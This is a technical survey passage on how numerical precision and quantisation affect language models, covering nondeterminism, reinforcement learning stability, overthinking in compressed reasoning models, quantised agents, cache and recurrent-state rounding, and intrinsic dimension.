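Even an uncompressed model can give different answers on different computers, as in Kübler and colleagues' repeated runs, because the order in which numbers are added affects the rounding. In BF16, the next value above 1 is 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one by one gives 1, because each sum rounds down to 1.

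Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on four models in 12 setups, which combined two chip types, two chip counts and three batch sizes (the number of questions processed together). The models always picked the most likely token. The table shows the standard deviation across setups on AIME 2024, a maths competition.

| Model | Accuracy in BF16 | Accuracy in FP16 | Accuracy in FP32 | Answer length in BF16 |
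|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 points | 6.0 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 1.3 points | 0 | 119 tokens |

The first two are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9% in one setup, but in another the two probabilities were within 0.01 points of each other and "have" ranked first. The answer lengths aren't directly comparable, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. The differences in accuracy also look large partly because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9.2 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the same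 model's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point.

This variation makes single runs unreliable, so a gap of several points on AIME between a quantised model and its original could come from the hardware setup alone. But BF16 doesn't necessarily make models less accurate on average. Qi and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each AIME 2024 problem from a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model, and its average accuracy was 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32.

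### A mismatch that grows with length

In reinforcement learning, tiny numerical differences can add up over an answer even if they don't change any of its tokens. One program usually generates the answers and another calculates the updates. Both use the same weights, but they do the arithmetic differently, so they get slightly different probabilities for each token.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the errors in their logarithms add up. If each log-probability is off by 0.01 in a random direction, the total for a 10,000-token answer is off by about 1, which changes the answer's probability by a factor of about 2.7. If the errors all have the same sign, the total is off by 100. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch grew with answer length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

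They then trained the 1.5-billion-weight model on 1,460 maths problems that it already solved 20–80% of the time, so a sound training method should bring it close to 100%. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, BF16 training peaked at 73% or 84%, depending on the software, and then collapsed. Training in FP16 reached 99%. Correcting for the mismatch over each whole answer kept BF16 training stable, but the model learned slowly and reached only 95%.

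BF16 training also became stable when an FP32 copy of the model generated the answers, although this made generation almost three times slower. The stability is good evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse. But the mismatch may not explain all of FP16's advantage, since Nazemi and colleagues found that models learned faster in FP16 even after the mismatch was gone.

### Reasoning past the right answer

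Heavy compression makes some reasoning models less accurate and makes their answers much longer. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500 in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*. With 4-bit weights, the model did about as well as the original and wrote answers of similar length. The table shows more aggressive compression, including FlatQuant, which transforms weights and activations to make them easier to round.

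| Version | Accuracy | Average reasoning length | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that had reached the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (BF16) | 85.6% | 5,200 tokens | 72 | 19 (26%) |
| GPTQ, 3-bit weights | 71.6% | 6,800 tokens | 142 | 39 (27%) |
| FlatQuant, W4A4KV4 | 66.4% | 8,000 tokens | 168 | 64 (38%) |
| AWQ, 3-bit weights | 47.0% | 23,400 tokens | 265 | 139 (52%) |

With 3-bit AWQ, the model wrote 4.5 times as many tokens. Storing weights in 3 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory read for each token by a factor of 5.3 at most, so the longer answers cancel nearly all of the potential speedup.

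The last column counts what the researchers call overthinking errors, where the model reached the right answer somewhere in its chain of thought but then questioned it or tried another approach, and didn't give it as the final answer. The researchers classified some failures by hand and had GPT-5 classify the rest, after adjusting its instructions until its labels matched theirs more than 95% of the time.

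Overthinking accounts for 120 of the 193 extra errors with AWQ. But even if the model had kept every right answer it reached, its accuracy would have been only 74.8%, so it had also become worse at finding right answers. A long, wandering chain of thought has more chances to reach the right answer without sound reasoning. With GPTQ, overthinking made up about the same share of errors as in the original model, so it isn't the main effect of every 3-bit method.

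### Errors at uncertain positions

To find where the extra reasoning came from, Lotfi and colleagues ran the original and 3-bit AWQ models on the same text and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The divergence rose with the original model's entropy, a measure of how widely its probability is spread over possible next tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Their predictions differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols and formatting.

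Because of softmax, similar errors in the scores change an uncertain prediction much more than a confident one. Hesitation words were two to four times as common among the top 20 candidates at uncertain positions as at confident ones, so they are often among the tokens that small errors can promote, even if rounding doesn't affect them in any special way. Each hesitation word may start a new line of reasoning, with more uncertain positions where this can happen again.

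The researchers tested this by lowering the scores of 50 hesitation words by a fixed amount whenever the model chose a token. Lowering a word's score by 1 cuts its odds to 37% of what they were. In a model compressed with 3-bit AWQ, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.0% to 61.2% and cut the average length from 23,400 to 12,900 tokens. Overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58, while other errors rose slightly, from 126 to 136. The researchers tried several amounts and these results are for the best one, so they are somewhat optimistic.

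Penalising other words didn't have the same effect. Averaged over five benchmarks and six compression settings, penalising 50 random tokens made almost no difference. Penalising the 50 tokens on which the two models agreed most closely made answers up to 41% longer and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points. Raising the scores of hesitation words, rather than penalising them, made answers up to 445% longer.

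This is strong evidence that hesitation words affect the length of the reasoning, but weaker evidence that quantisation creates a separate problem, because the penalty also helped the original model. It raised that model's average accuracy from 48.5% to 50.7% and shortened its answers by about 9%.

### Milder effects in larger models

The fourfold increase in length occurred only in the smallest model with one compression method. The next table gives averages over five maths, science and programming tests for the original models and their 3-bit AWQ versions.

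| Model | Original accuracy | 3-bit accuracy | Original length | 3-bit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 48.5% | 29.0% | 11,200 tokens | 28,000 tokens |
| Qwen 7B | 63.5% | 57.3% | 9,000 tokens | 11,000 tokens |
| Llama 8B | 61.3% | 46.8% | 9,600 tokens | 10,100 tokens |
| Qwen 14B | 70.7% | 66.7% | 8,500 tokens | 9,700 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0% | 72.9% | 9,900 tokens | 10,500 tokens |

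Larger models generally lose less accuracy, but size isn't the only factor. Llama 8B lost more than twice as much as the slightly smaller Qwen 7B. Llama's answers hardly got longer, so overlong reasoning can't explain most of its loss. QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, also lost more than Qwen 14B. The other four models learned from a larger model's output, but the study doesn't establish whether this difference in training matters.

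### Growth from one reasoning step to the next

A long calculation can also go wrong because each step builds on earlier mistakes. The recurrence that Zhou and colleagues used for errors passing between blocks also gives a simplified picture of this process. In it, each step multiplies the earlier error by a gain and adds a new error. When the gain is above 1, a model that makes larger new errors than another can end up with a smaller total error if its gain is lower. The numbers below are only an illustration.

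| Steps | New error of 1, gain of 1.5 | New error of 2, gain of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 113 | 52 |

In *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found this kind of trade-off in small language models. The upper limit they derived for the final error multiplies the new error at each step by an amplification factor, which measures how strongly later steps respond to changes in earlier ones. They then fine-tuned Qwen-1.5B to carry out graph algorithms step by step, including one that finds the shortest route through a network of 10 points.

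Fine-tuning with 1-bit weights increased the error at each step but cut the amplification factor 3.6-fold on Dijkstra's algorithm and 5.8-fold on Prim's, so the final error was lower. The full method also leaves out some reasoning steps during training. Across seven tasks, it was 3.5% more accurate on average than the alternatives, and removing the quantisation made it 3.2% less accurate.

Training with rounded weights may steer the model towards solutions that are less sensitive to small changes, but this wouldn't help a model rounded only after training. For Llama-1B and Gemma-2B, the limit was 100,000 to a million times larger than the measured effect, so it is more useful for comparing training methods than for predicting errors.

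### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a model that works on a task over many turns, using tools such as a database or a program that runs code. One different token can change which tool it uses, and therefore what information it gets back. But an agent can retry a failed action, so more errors along the way don't always lead to more failed tasks.

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested six models as customer-service agents, with 456 conversations for each model, precision and type of task. Rounding the weights to 4 bits didn't significantly change the final score in any of ten comparisons, but it could increase errors in individual actions. When Gemma-4-31B handled phone and internet problems, the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%, while its score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%.

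Both the original model and its 4-bit version called existing tools that only the customer could use, such as one for switching on airplane mode. Of the 4-bit version's 1,646 mistaken calls, only three were to a tool that the original had never wrongly called. The researchers think rounding mostly changes decisions that were already close, but they didn't have the token probabilities to check. Qwen-3.6-27B made this mistake in only 0.4% of calls before rounding, and that rate hardly changed at 4 bits.

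The score stayed level because the test allows ten failed calls per conversation, and both versions of Gemma went on to succeed in 55% of the conversations with at least one failure. The researchers used the recorded conversations to recalculate the scores under stricter limits. The gap between the original and 4-bit models grew from 1.3 points with ten allowed failures to 7.5 with five and 16.7 with two. Agents might behave differently if they ran under a stricter limit, but the result suggests that 4-bit rounding is riskier where mistakes are hard to undo. Asking the agent to diagnose each failed call and reminding it which tools it had cut the 4-bit model's mistaken calls to 2.9% and raised its score to 71.3%.

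Compression can also change how programming agents work without clearly changing their scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) gave competition problems to agents that could run and revise their code. The original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running it at least once. With 4-bit AWQ weights, it solved none without running code and 25 after running it. These totals, 27 and 25 out of 345 attempts, are too low to rule out a meaningful loss. The 32-billion-weight model's accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points from 13.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

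### Are the changed decisions worse?

When a 4-bit agent acts differently from the original model, its action isn't necessarily worse. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents*, using Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. They let the 4-bit agent work until its action first differed from the one the original would have taken, substituted the original's action, and let the 4-bit agent finish. The substitution changed the outcome of 15.5–20.9% of tasks, but it turned success into failure about as often as it turned failure into success.

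Much of this sensitivity is unrelated to the number of bits. Substituting an action from another 4-bit version of the same model, made with different sample data, changed about as many outcomes. Even reversing the order of the details in a tool call, which didn't affect what the tool did, changed some outcomes.

The results were different at 3 bits. With plain rounding of the 8-billion-weight model, replacing one action lowered the success rate by 0.4 points, but letting the original model also finish the task raised it by 18.4 points. This suggests the damage was spread over many decisions. The test was exploratory, though, and the gain has a confidence interval of 9 to 28 points. Two of five settings with more aggressive compression than 4-bit weights showed a clear gain of this kind.

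Low-bit arithmetic can also make an agent's behaviour harder to reproduce. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared runs of the same model that either reused stored results for earlier text or recalculated them, which should make no difference mathematically. Across 80 tool-use tasks, Qwen2.5-7B took a different path in 37.4% of cases at 16 bits and 82.5% at 4 bits. Running the 4-bit weights through 16-bit arithmetic returned the rate to about the 16-bit level, so the extra variation came mainly from how the software computes with 4-bit weights rather than from the rounded values themselves. On a separate maths test, reusing stored results changed some answers but had no detectable effect on overall accuracy.

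It is less clear whether quantised agents are worse at recovering from mistakes. In *SteerDistill* (2026), quantised agents that retried without help chose a correct action at only 9.6% of the turns where they had departed from a successful run by the original model. This is compatible with the 55% that Jang and colleagues found, because they counted whole conversations that succeeded after a failed call, and many failed calls are easy to fix.

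Such results can also depend on the scoring. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 20 tasks in which tools temporarily failed. With one prompt, the 8-bit version scored 28.3 points higher. When Hu rescored the same runs with stricter output-format rules, the 4-bit version scored 15 points higher.

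## Stored states that are reused, and whether more steps can replace precision

Language models store some activations and reuse them, so an error in a stored number can affect many predictions. How far the error spreads depends on how the model uses the number. A model rounds each KV cache entry once and reads that rounded copy for all later tokens. A recurrent layer rewrites a single fixed-size state at every token, so each rounding error enters the next update. A looped network passes its hidden state through the same layers several times, so errors from one pass enter the next.

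*Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (Shin, 2026) compares a cache and a recurrent state inside the same models. In the Qwen3.5 family, one layer in four uses ordinary attention with a KV cache, and the others use recurrent states. The table shows how much the loss of the 0.8-billion-weight model rose when Shin rounded only the cache or only the recurrent states.

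| Bits | KV cache rounded | Recurrent state rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | not tested | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 1.049 |
| 3 | 0.135 | not tested |
| 2 | 0.439 | not tested |

At 4 bits, rounding the state did 37 times as much damage as rounding the cache. Rounding the state also did far more damage in the 9-billion-weight model, at 0.283 compared with 0.006 for the cache. These figures cover 256 tokens of text. Over 1,024 tokens, the damage from an 8-bit state in the smaller model rose from 0.015 to 0.051, while the damage from a 4-bit cache stayed at about 0.03.

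### Rounded once, read many times

Cache errors can build up even though a rounded key never changes. The model reads the rounded cache when it processes each new token, which makes that token's hidden states slightly wrong, and it then computes the token's keys and values from those hidden states. Muller, Bich and colleagues (2026) found in *KVarN* that the largest key errors are mostly errors of length, where rounding makes a token's key too long or too short. Correcting the worst 5% of errors brought the model's predictions closer to the original's than correcting the other 95%.

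KVarN therefore rotates the keys and values to spread out outliers, rescales the tokens and channels until their variances are even, and then rounds to 2 bits. It uses 2.3 bits per number, including the scales. The table compares it on Qwen3-4B with QuaRot's rotation and with KIVI, PolarQuant and TurboQuant, three methods designed for the cache.

| Cache | Bits per number | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
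|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 61.1% | 82.6% |
| KVarN | 2.3 | 60.0% | 79.2% |
| QuaRot | 2.3 | 56.7% | 78.9% |
| KIVI | 2.3 | 55.5% | 77.8% |
| PolarQuant | 3.3 | 52.2% | 71.1% |
| TurboQuant | 4.6 | 48.9% | 77.0% |

The AIME differences between the 2.3-bit methods could be noise, because each score averages only three runs of 30 problems. Qwen3-4B's loss of 3.4 points on MATH-500 is better evidence that 2-bit precision still reduces its accuracy. Phi-4-14B lost only 0.1 points on the same test.

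A good method for storing the cache at 4 bits loses almost no accuracy. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) reports that a model with 770 billion weights scored within 0.12 points of its 16-bit-cache results on three tasks, while the cache for a million tokens shrank from 90 to 34 GiB. However, a different 4-bit implementation on another model lost over 5 points on retrieval.

Researchers have stored the cache at much lower precision. In *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026), a cache of about 1.25 bits per number lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score on maths, science and programming from 67.2% to 60.6%. Since cached entries stay fixed, a method can also fit their rounding errors to how the model will read them. *WUSH-KV* (Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues, 2026) uses typical queries to choose a transformation for the keys, and keeps the first and most recent tokens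 in full precision.

### Rewritten at every token

A recurrent state is a matrix that returns a value when the layer multiplies it by a key. In the Qwen3.5 models, each new token first shrinks the whole state by a decay factor between 0 and 1. The layer then looks up what the state returns for the new key and moves that answer towards the new value, a step called the delta rule. For rounding errors this gives

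error after a token ≤ decay × error before it + new rounding error

Old errors fade, but every token can add another. If each new error has a length of at most 1, the total error's length can't exceed 1 / (1 − decay), which is 2 for a decay of 0.5 and 100 for a decay of 0.99. A slowly fading memory is useful to the model but also keeps errors for longer.

In *STEPQuant*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion weights. They averaged results across seven tests of reasoning, programming and following instructions, with answers of up to 65,536 tokens.

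| Recurrent state | Qwen, average | Qwen, AIME 2026 | Kimi, average | Kimi, AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (FP32) | 80.6% | 87.7% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| Plain 8-bit | 71.9% | 78.5% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Plain 6-bit | 45.0% | 34.0% | 45.7% | 22.7% |
| Plain 4-bit | 12.7% | 0% | 21.6% | 0% |
| STEPQuant, 6-bit | 80.6% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| STEPQuant, 4-bit | 80.5% | 86.3% | 58.5% | 59.2% |

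With plain 4-bit states, Kimi's answers averaged about 63,400 tokens on AIME and 64,200 on HMMT, another maths competition. Most must have run to the length limit, and the model scored zero on both. Plain 8-bit states lowered Qwen's score by only 1.5 points on six tests with short answers, compared with 8.7 points on those with long answers. The tests differ in more than length, but the gap is consistent with errors accumulating over longer answers.

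STEPQuant gives more bits to the parts of the state that fade slowly and have large rounding errors. It keeps a few of the riskiest parts in FP16, about 1.4% of the attention heads in Qwen. It also gives each row and column of the state its own scale, because outliers occur along both. It rounds more finely in the rows whose errors affect the layer's output most. With these additions, the "4-bit" version uses 4.6 bits per number for Qwen and 4.3 for Kimi.

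At 4 bits, the new scales matter more than the extra bits and FP16 parts. On three of Qwen's tests, where the original averaged 84.6%, the new scales alone gave 74.0%, the extra bits and FP16 parts alone gave 12.9%, and all of them together gave 84.7%. However, the 4-bit version lowered the average of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, from 70.2% to 54.1%, while the 6-bit version averaged 71.0%.

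It is less certain that slow fading explains where the damage comes from. Yao and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between how long a head keeps its memory and how much error it accumulates. Shin rounded one layer's state at a time and found no correlation between how much the loss rose and how slowly that layer's state faded. The first recurrent layer accounted for 38% of the summed damage in the 0.8-billion-weight model and 80% in the 4-billion-weight one, although its memory was among the shortest. The two results are compatible, since a large error in a state needn't have a large effect on the prediction. Shin's test used only eight short texts per model.

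The update rule may matter too. Falcon-H1, which uses the Mamba-2 design, adds new information to its state without first looking up the old answer. Rounding that state to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.004, which is within the margin of error. But Falcon-H1 also differs from Qwen3.5 in its architecture and training, so this doesn't prove that the delta rule causes the fragility.

Long answers can get much worse even when the loss rises only slightly. In the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model, an 8-bit state raised the loss by 0.004 but cut accuracy on 200 maths problems from 60.0% to 34.5%. A 4-bit cache lowered accuracy only to 59.5%. The cache's precision mattered more than the state's for finding a code hidden in a long text, but only a 2-bit cache clearly hurt performance, cutting the smallest model's success rate from 100% to 32% on texts of 4,000 tokens.

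### The same layers again

A looped language model gets extra depth without extra weights. Ouro 1.4B, for example, runs its 24 layers four times for each token. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LoopQ*, bound the error in its hidden state with the same kind of recurrence that Zhou and colleagues used for errors passing between blocks:

error after a loop ≤ sensitivity × error before it + new error from the loop

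The sensitivity, which replaces the gain, is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply a difference between two hidden states. An error from the first of four loops passes through three more, so it has the most chances to grow. The bound ignores any cancellation between errors, such as that across ordinary layers, so the real error may be much smaller.

Looping also makes it harder to choose a scale. The same layer receives activations of different sizes in each loop, so a scale wide enough for the largest is too coarse for the smallest. LoopQ stores a separate activation scale for each loop, gives a few groups of weights loop-specific transformations, and adds a small adapter that corrects the hidden state between loops. The table shows average accuracy on five tests for Ouro 1.4B with 4-bit weights, activations and KV cache. FlatQuant is a method for models without loops.

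| Version | Average accuracy | Memory for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original (BF16) | 64.1% | 2.67 GiB |
| FlatQuant, shared by all loops | 23.6% | 1.03 GiB |
| LoopQ | 59.0% | 1.13 GiB |
| FlatQuant, fitted separately to each loop | 61.4% | 2.83 GiB |

Shared FlatQuant reduces the model's accuracy to roughly chance. Sharing one set of scales and transformations across loops seems to cause most of this loss, rather than accumulated error. In the version in the last row, each loop has its own quantised copy of the weights, and the model loses less than 3 points even though errors still pass from loop to loop. LoopQ's adapter, which targets those errors, accounts for only 1.5 points of its accuracy.

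After compression with LoopQ, Ouro's score fell from 92.3% to 87.3% on the GSM8K maths problems, but it fell further on the HumanEval programming test, from 78.0% to 62.2%.

### Trading bits for steps

Repeated steps can accumulate error, but they might also average it out. In *When Can Depth Replace Precision?*, Soltanalian (2026) studies networks that replace one precise computation with D small steps, each chosen from a fixed set of low-precision operations and scaled by 1/D.

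Suppose each step can add only 0 or 1, the total is divided by the number of steps, and the target is 1/3. With 10 steps, the network can add 1 three times and get 0.3. With 100 steps it can get 0.33, which reduces the error from 0.033 to 0.0033. No number of steps can reach a target of 1.2, because an average of 0s and 1s can't exceed 1. Soltanalian proves more generally that the error is at most a fixed amount plus C/D, where D is the number of steps and C is a constant that depends on the operations. The 1/D rate can't be improved in general, because for one target even the best sequence of operations has an error of about 0.18/D.

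This assumes that the network stores its state exactly between steps. If it rounds the whole state after every step, with an error of at most ρ each time, the limit becomes roughly

error ≤ floor + C/D + D × ρ

With C = 1, ρ = 0.0001 and no floor, the error limit is 0.101 for 10 steps, 0.02 for 100 and 0.101 for 1,000. The best number of steps is about √(C/ρ), which is 100 here. To keep the error falling as 1/D, the stored state needs about two more bits each time the number of steps doubles. Extra steps can therefore replace bits in the operations, but they need more bits in the state. The limit describes the worst case, and real errors may partly cancel.

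Using more steps can increase the error when the state is rounded after each one. Suppose a state starts at 0 and each of D steps adds 1/D, so it should end at 1, but the network can store only multiples of 0.25. With four steps, each adds exactly 0.25 and the state ends at 1. With ten steps, each adds 0.1, which is less than half a rounding step, so the state rounds back to 0 every time and the final error is 1. In general, the state never moves if D is greater than 2 divided by the rounding step. Weight updates in training can be lost for the same reason.

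### Carrying the remainder

Error feedback, which Gao and Gao also tried for weight updates, fixes this by adding the remainder from each rounding to the next update. With ten steps of 0.1, the first five go as follows.

| Step | Update plus remainder | Rounded update | New remainder | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
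| 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The next five steps repeat the pattern, and the state ends at exactly 1. At every step, the state plus the remainder equals the exact total, so the state is never off by more than half a rounding step. When the updates depend on the state, an error can grow over later steps. Soltanalian proves that even then, the term D × ρ shrinks to a single rounding error times a growth factor that doesn't depend on D.

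The remainder needs its own storage. In the example it is always a multiple of 0.05 between −0.10 and 0.10, so 3 bits are enough. If the network rounds the remainder too coarsely, a term that grows with D comes back.

Soltanalian's result also requires the extra steps to be finer versions of the same computation. Splitting a trained block into smaller steps can change its output even at full precision, so the theory gives no reason to expect adding layers to an existing 4-bit model to restore its accuracy.

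The remedy works well in recurrent states, where each token is a step. Shin tested it on the same 200 maths problems, on which the original Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights scored 60.0%.

| Bits in the state | Ordinary rounding | With error feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34.5% | 60.0% |
| 6 | 10.5% | 56.0% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 34.5% |

The 6-bit score is too close to the original's to count as a loss, given 200 problems and one run each. However, Shin stores the remainder in 16 bits, so a 6-bit state and its remainder take 22 bits per number while the model generates text, more than the original 16. Shin leaves the remainder out of the memory figures because a server needs it only for requests in progress. STEPQuant stores no remainder, so it saves memory during those requests too.

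Stochastic rounding preserves small weight updates in training, but it worked much worse than rounding to nearest for recurrent states. With a 4-bit state and a 4-bit cache, it raised the smallest model's loss by 5.2, compared with 1.1 for rounding to nearest. When a state has barely changed, rounding to nearest usually returns the same stored value and adds no new error, but stochastic rounding adds a random error at every token. In Shin's tests, random noise of the same size as the rounding error raised the loss by 10.

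### Arithmetic with a fixed number of bits

Some calculations need more bits as the input gets longer. Adding up a thousand nines gives 9,000, which takes 14 bits to store exactly. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about this effect in transformers with a fixed number of layers. The table shows how wide the network's hidden state must be for numbers with n digits.

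| Task | Fixed number of bits | Bits grow with the logarithm of input length |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | At most proportional to n² | Constant |
| Adding many numbers | Larger than any polynomial | Constant |
| Multiplying two numbers | Larger than any polynomial | At most proportional to n² |

The proof compares the network to a logic circuit. A transformer with a fixed number of bits and layers and a polynomial width can do no more than a fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Such circuits can't tell whether most of their inputs are 1 unless they are enormous. A network that could add many numbers or multiply long ones could also do this, so it would have to be enormous too.

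The theorem assumes that every number inside the network has the same small number of bits, however long the input is. Most 4-bit language models don't meet this assumption, because they round only the weights or add up products in FP32. The theorem also concerns growth with input length, so it doesn't predict the length at which a particular model will fail. In experiments with small transformers and Llama-3.1-8B, Feng and colleagues found that lower precision did little harm when the models added two numbers but clearly hurt when they added several or multiplied.

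The theorem also assumes a fixed number of layers and a model that writes the answer directly, so it doesn't rule out using extra steps to make up for lower precision. A model that writes out its intermediate sums stores them as tokens. Quantisation doesn't round tokens, although it can still make the model write a wrong one.

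## How many dimensions a representation needs

An air temperature given in Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvin has three coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of one, because any one of the numbers determines the other two. Precision, the number of bits used for each coordinate, is separate from dimension. Rounding a network's hidden states lowers their precision but keeps every coordinate. Compression can also remove coordinates, and how many it can safely remove depends partly on the intrinsic dimension.

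Extra coordinates can make up for low precision. At 20.3 °C, three thermometers that round to the nearest degree would read 20 °C, 69 °F and 293 K. Together, these readings place the temperature between 20.28 and 20.35 °C. That range is unusually narrow, but several coarse coordinates often contain more information than any one of them.

### Measuring intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of data can be estimated from the distances between neighbouring points. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it, and on a surface it quadruples them. The TwoNN method divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions the median of this ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.07 for ten. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues,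 2021) used a related method to estimate 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528 pixel values each.

These estimates are rough. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns that the common methods make different assumptions, so their results aren't directly comparable, and that estimates for text depend on the model that turned it into vectors.

Training has an intrinsic dimension too. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, froze a network's random starting weights and trained only a short list of numbers:

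weights = starting weights + fixed random matrix × short list

"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" restricted training to a random slice of the space of possible weights, and increased the slice's dimension until the network reached 90% of its normal accuracy. A network with 199,210 weights needed only 750 dimensions, and so 750 trainable numbers, to recognise handwritten digits this well. A random 750-dimensional slice can be expected to contain a good network only if good networks are very common, just as a random line through a room will usually miss a particular point but hit a particular wall.

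Pretraining greatly reduces how many numbers need to be trained. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained about 200 numbers to adapt RoBERTa, a model with 355 million weights, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The adapted model reached 90% of the accuracy achieved by training every weight. That 90% threshold is fairly lenient, since always giving the more common answer is right about two-thirds of the time.

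These results inspired low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a change to each matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, LoRA trained 4.7 million numbers and scored 91.7% on a test of sentence logic, compared with 89.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. On a database-query task it scored 73.4%, compared with 73.8%. LoRA shows that the change can be simple, but it is weak evidence about whether the model itself can be, because the model still needs all its original weights.

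### Why distances survive projection

A random projection replaces a vector with its rescaled dot products with k random vectors. Each squared dot product is a noisy estimate of the vector's squared length, and averaging k of them reduces the typical error to √(2/k). The difference between two points is also a vector, so the same error applies to the squared distance between them.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma turns this into a guarantee for every pair at once. The chance that one squared distance is off by more than a fraction e is about 2 × exp(−k × e²/4) at most, and n points have about n²/2 pairs. The expected number of bad pairs falls below one, so that at least one projection has none, when

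k = 8 ln(n) / e²

For a million points, this gives about 11,000 dimensions for 10% distortion of squared distances and 1,200 for 30%. The distances themselves are off by roughly half as much. The number of dimensions needed doesn't depend on how many coordinates the points started with. The 10% guarantee is useless for a hidden state with 5,120 coordinates, because it requires more coordinates than the vector has.

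Trained representations often need far fewer dimensions than the formula gives, because the formula has to hold for any set of points and for the worst of 500 billion pairs. With 256 dimensions, the error for a typical pair is only 9%. If the points lie close to a flat 50-dimensional surface, 50 well-chosen coordinates preserve nearly all the distances. Most tasks don't need every distance preserved; a classifier, for example, only has to keep points on the right side of a boundary.

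### More features than dimensions

Only 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other in a 4,096-dimensional space, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the number of directions whose pairwise cosines stay within fixed limits can grow exponentially with the dimension. A network can therefore store more features than it has coordinates, a method called superposition. It gives each feature its own direction, adds up the directions of the features that are present, and reads a feature by taking the dot product of that sum with the feature's direction.

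Features stored in random directions interfere with each other. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of 1/64, or 0.016. If m other features are present at equal strength, their contributions to the reading of one feature add up to about √m/64. With 48 other features, that is 0.11, which is small compared with the 1 that a present feature contributes. With 1,000, it is 0.5, and an absent feature will often register as present.

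Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions. The networks kept only two features when all five were usually present. When the features were rare, the networks kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, and used a threshold to remove most of the interference between them.

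### Cutting dimensions

Text embeddings are the easiest representations to use for testing how many coordinates are needed. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, and texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. Takeshita and colleagues found in 2025 that randomly removing half the coordinates causes only minor losses in search and classification (cited in Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2026, *When Is 0.1% Enough?*). This finding doesn't carry over to the hidden states of language models, where removing a few outlier dimensions can ruin the predictions.

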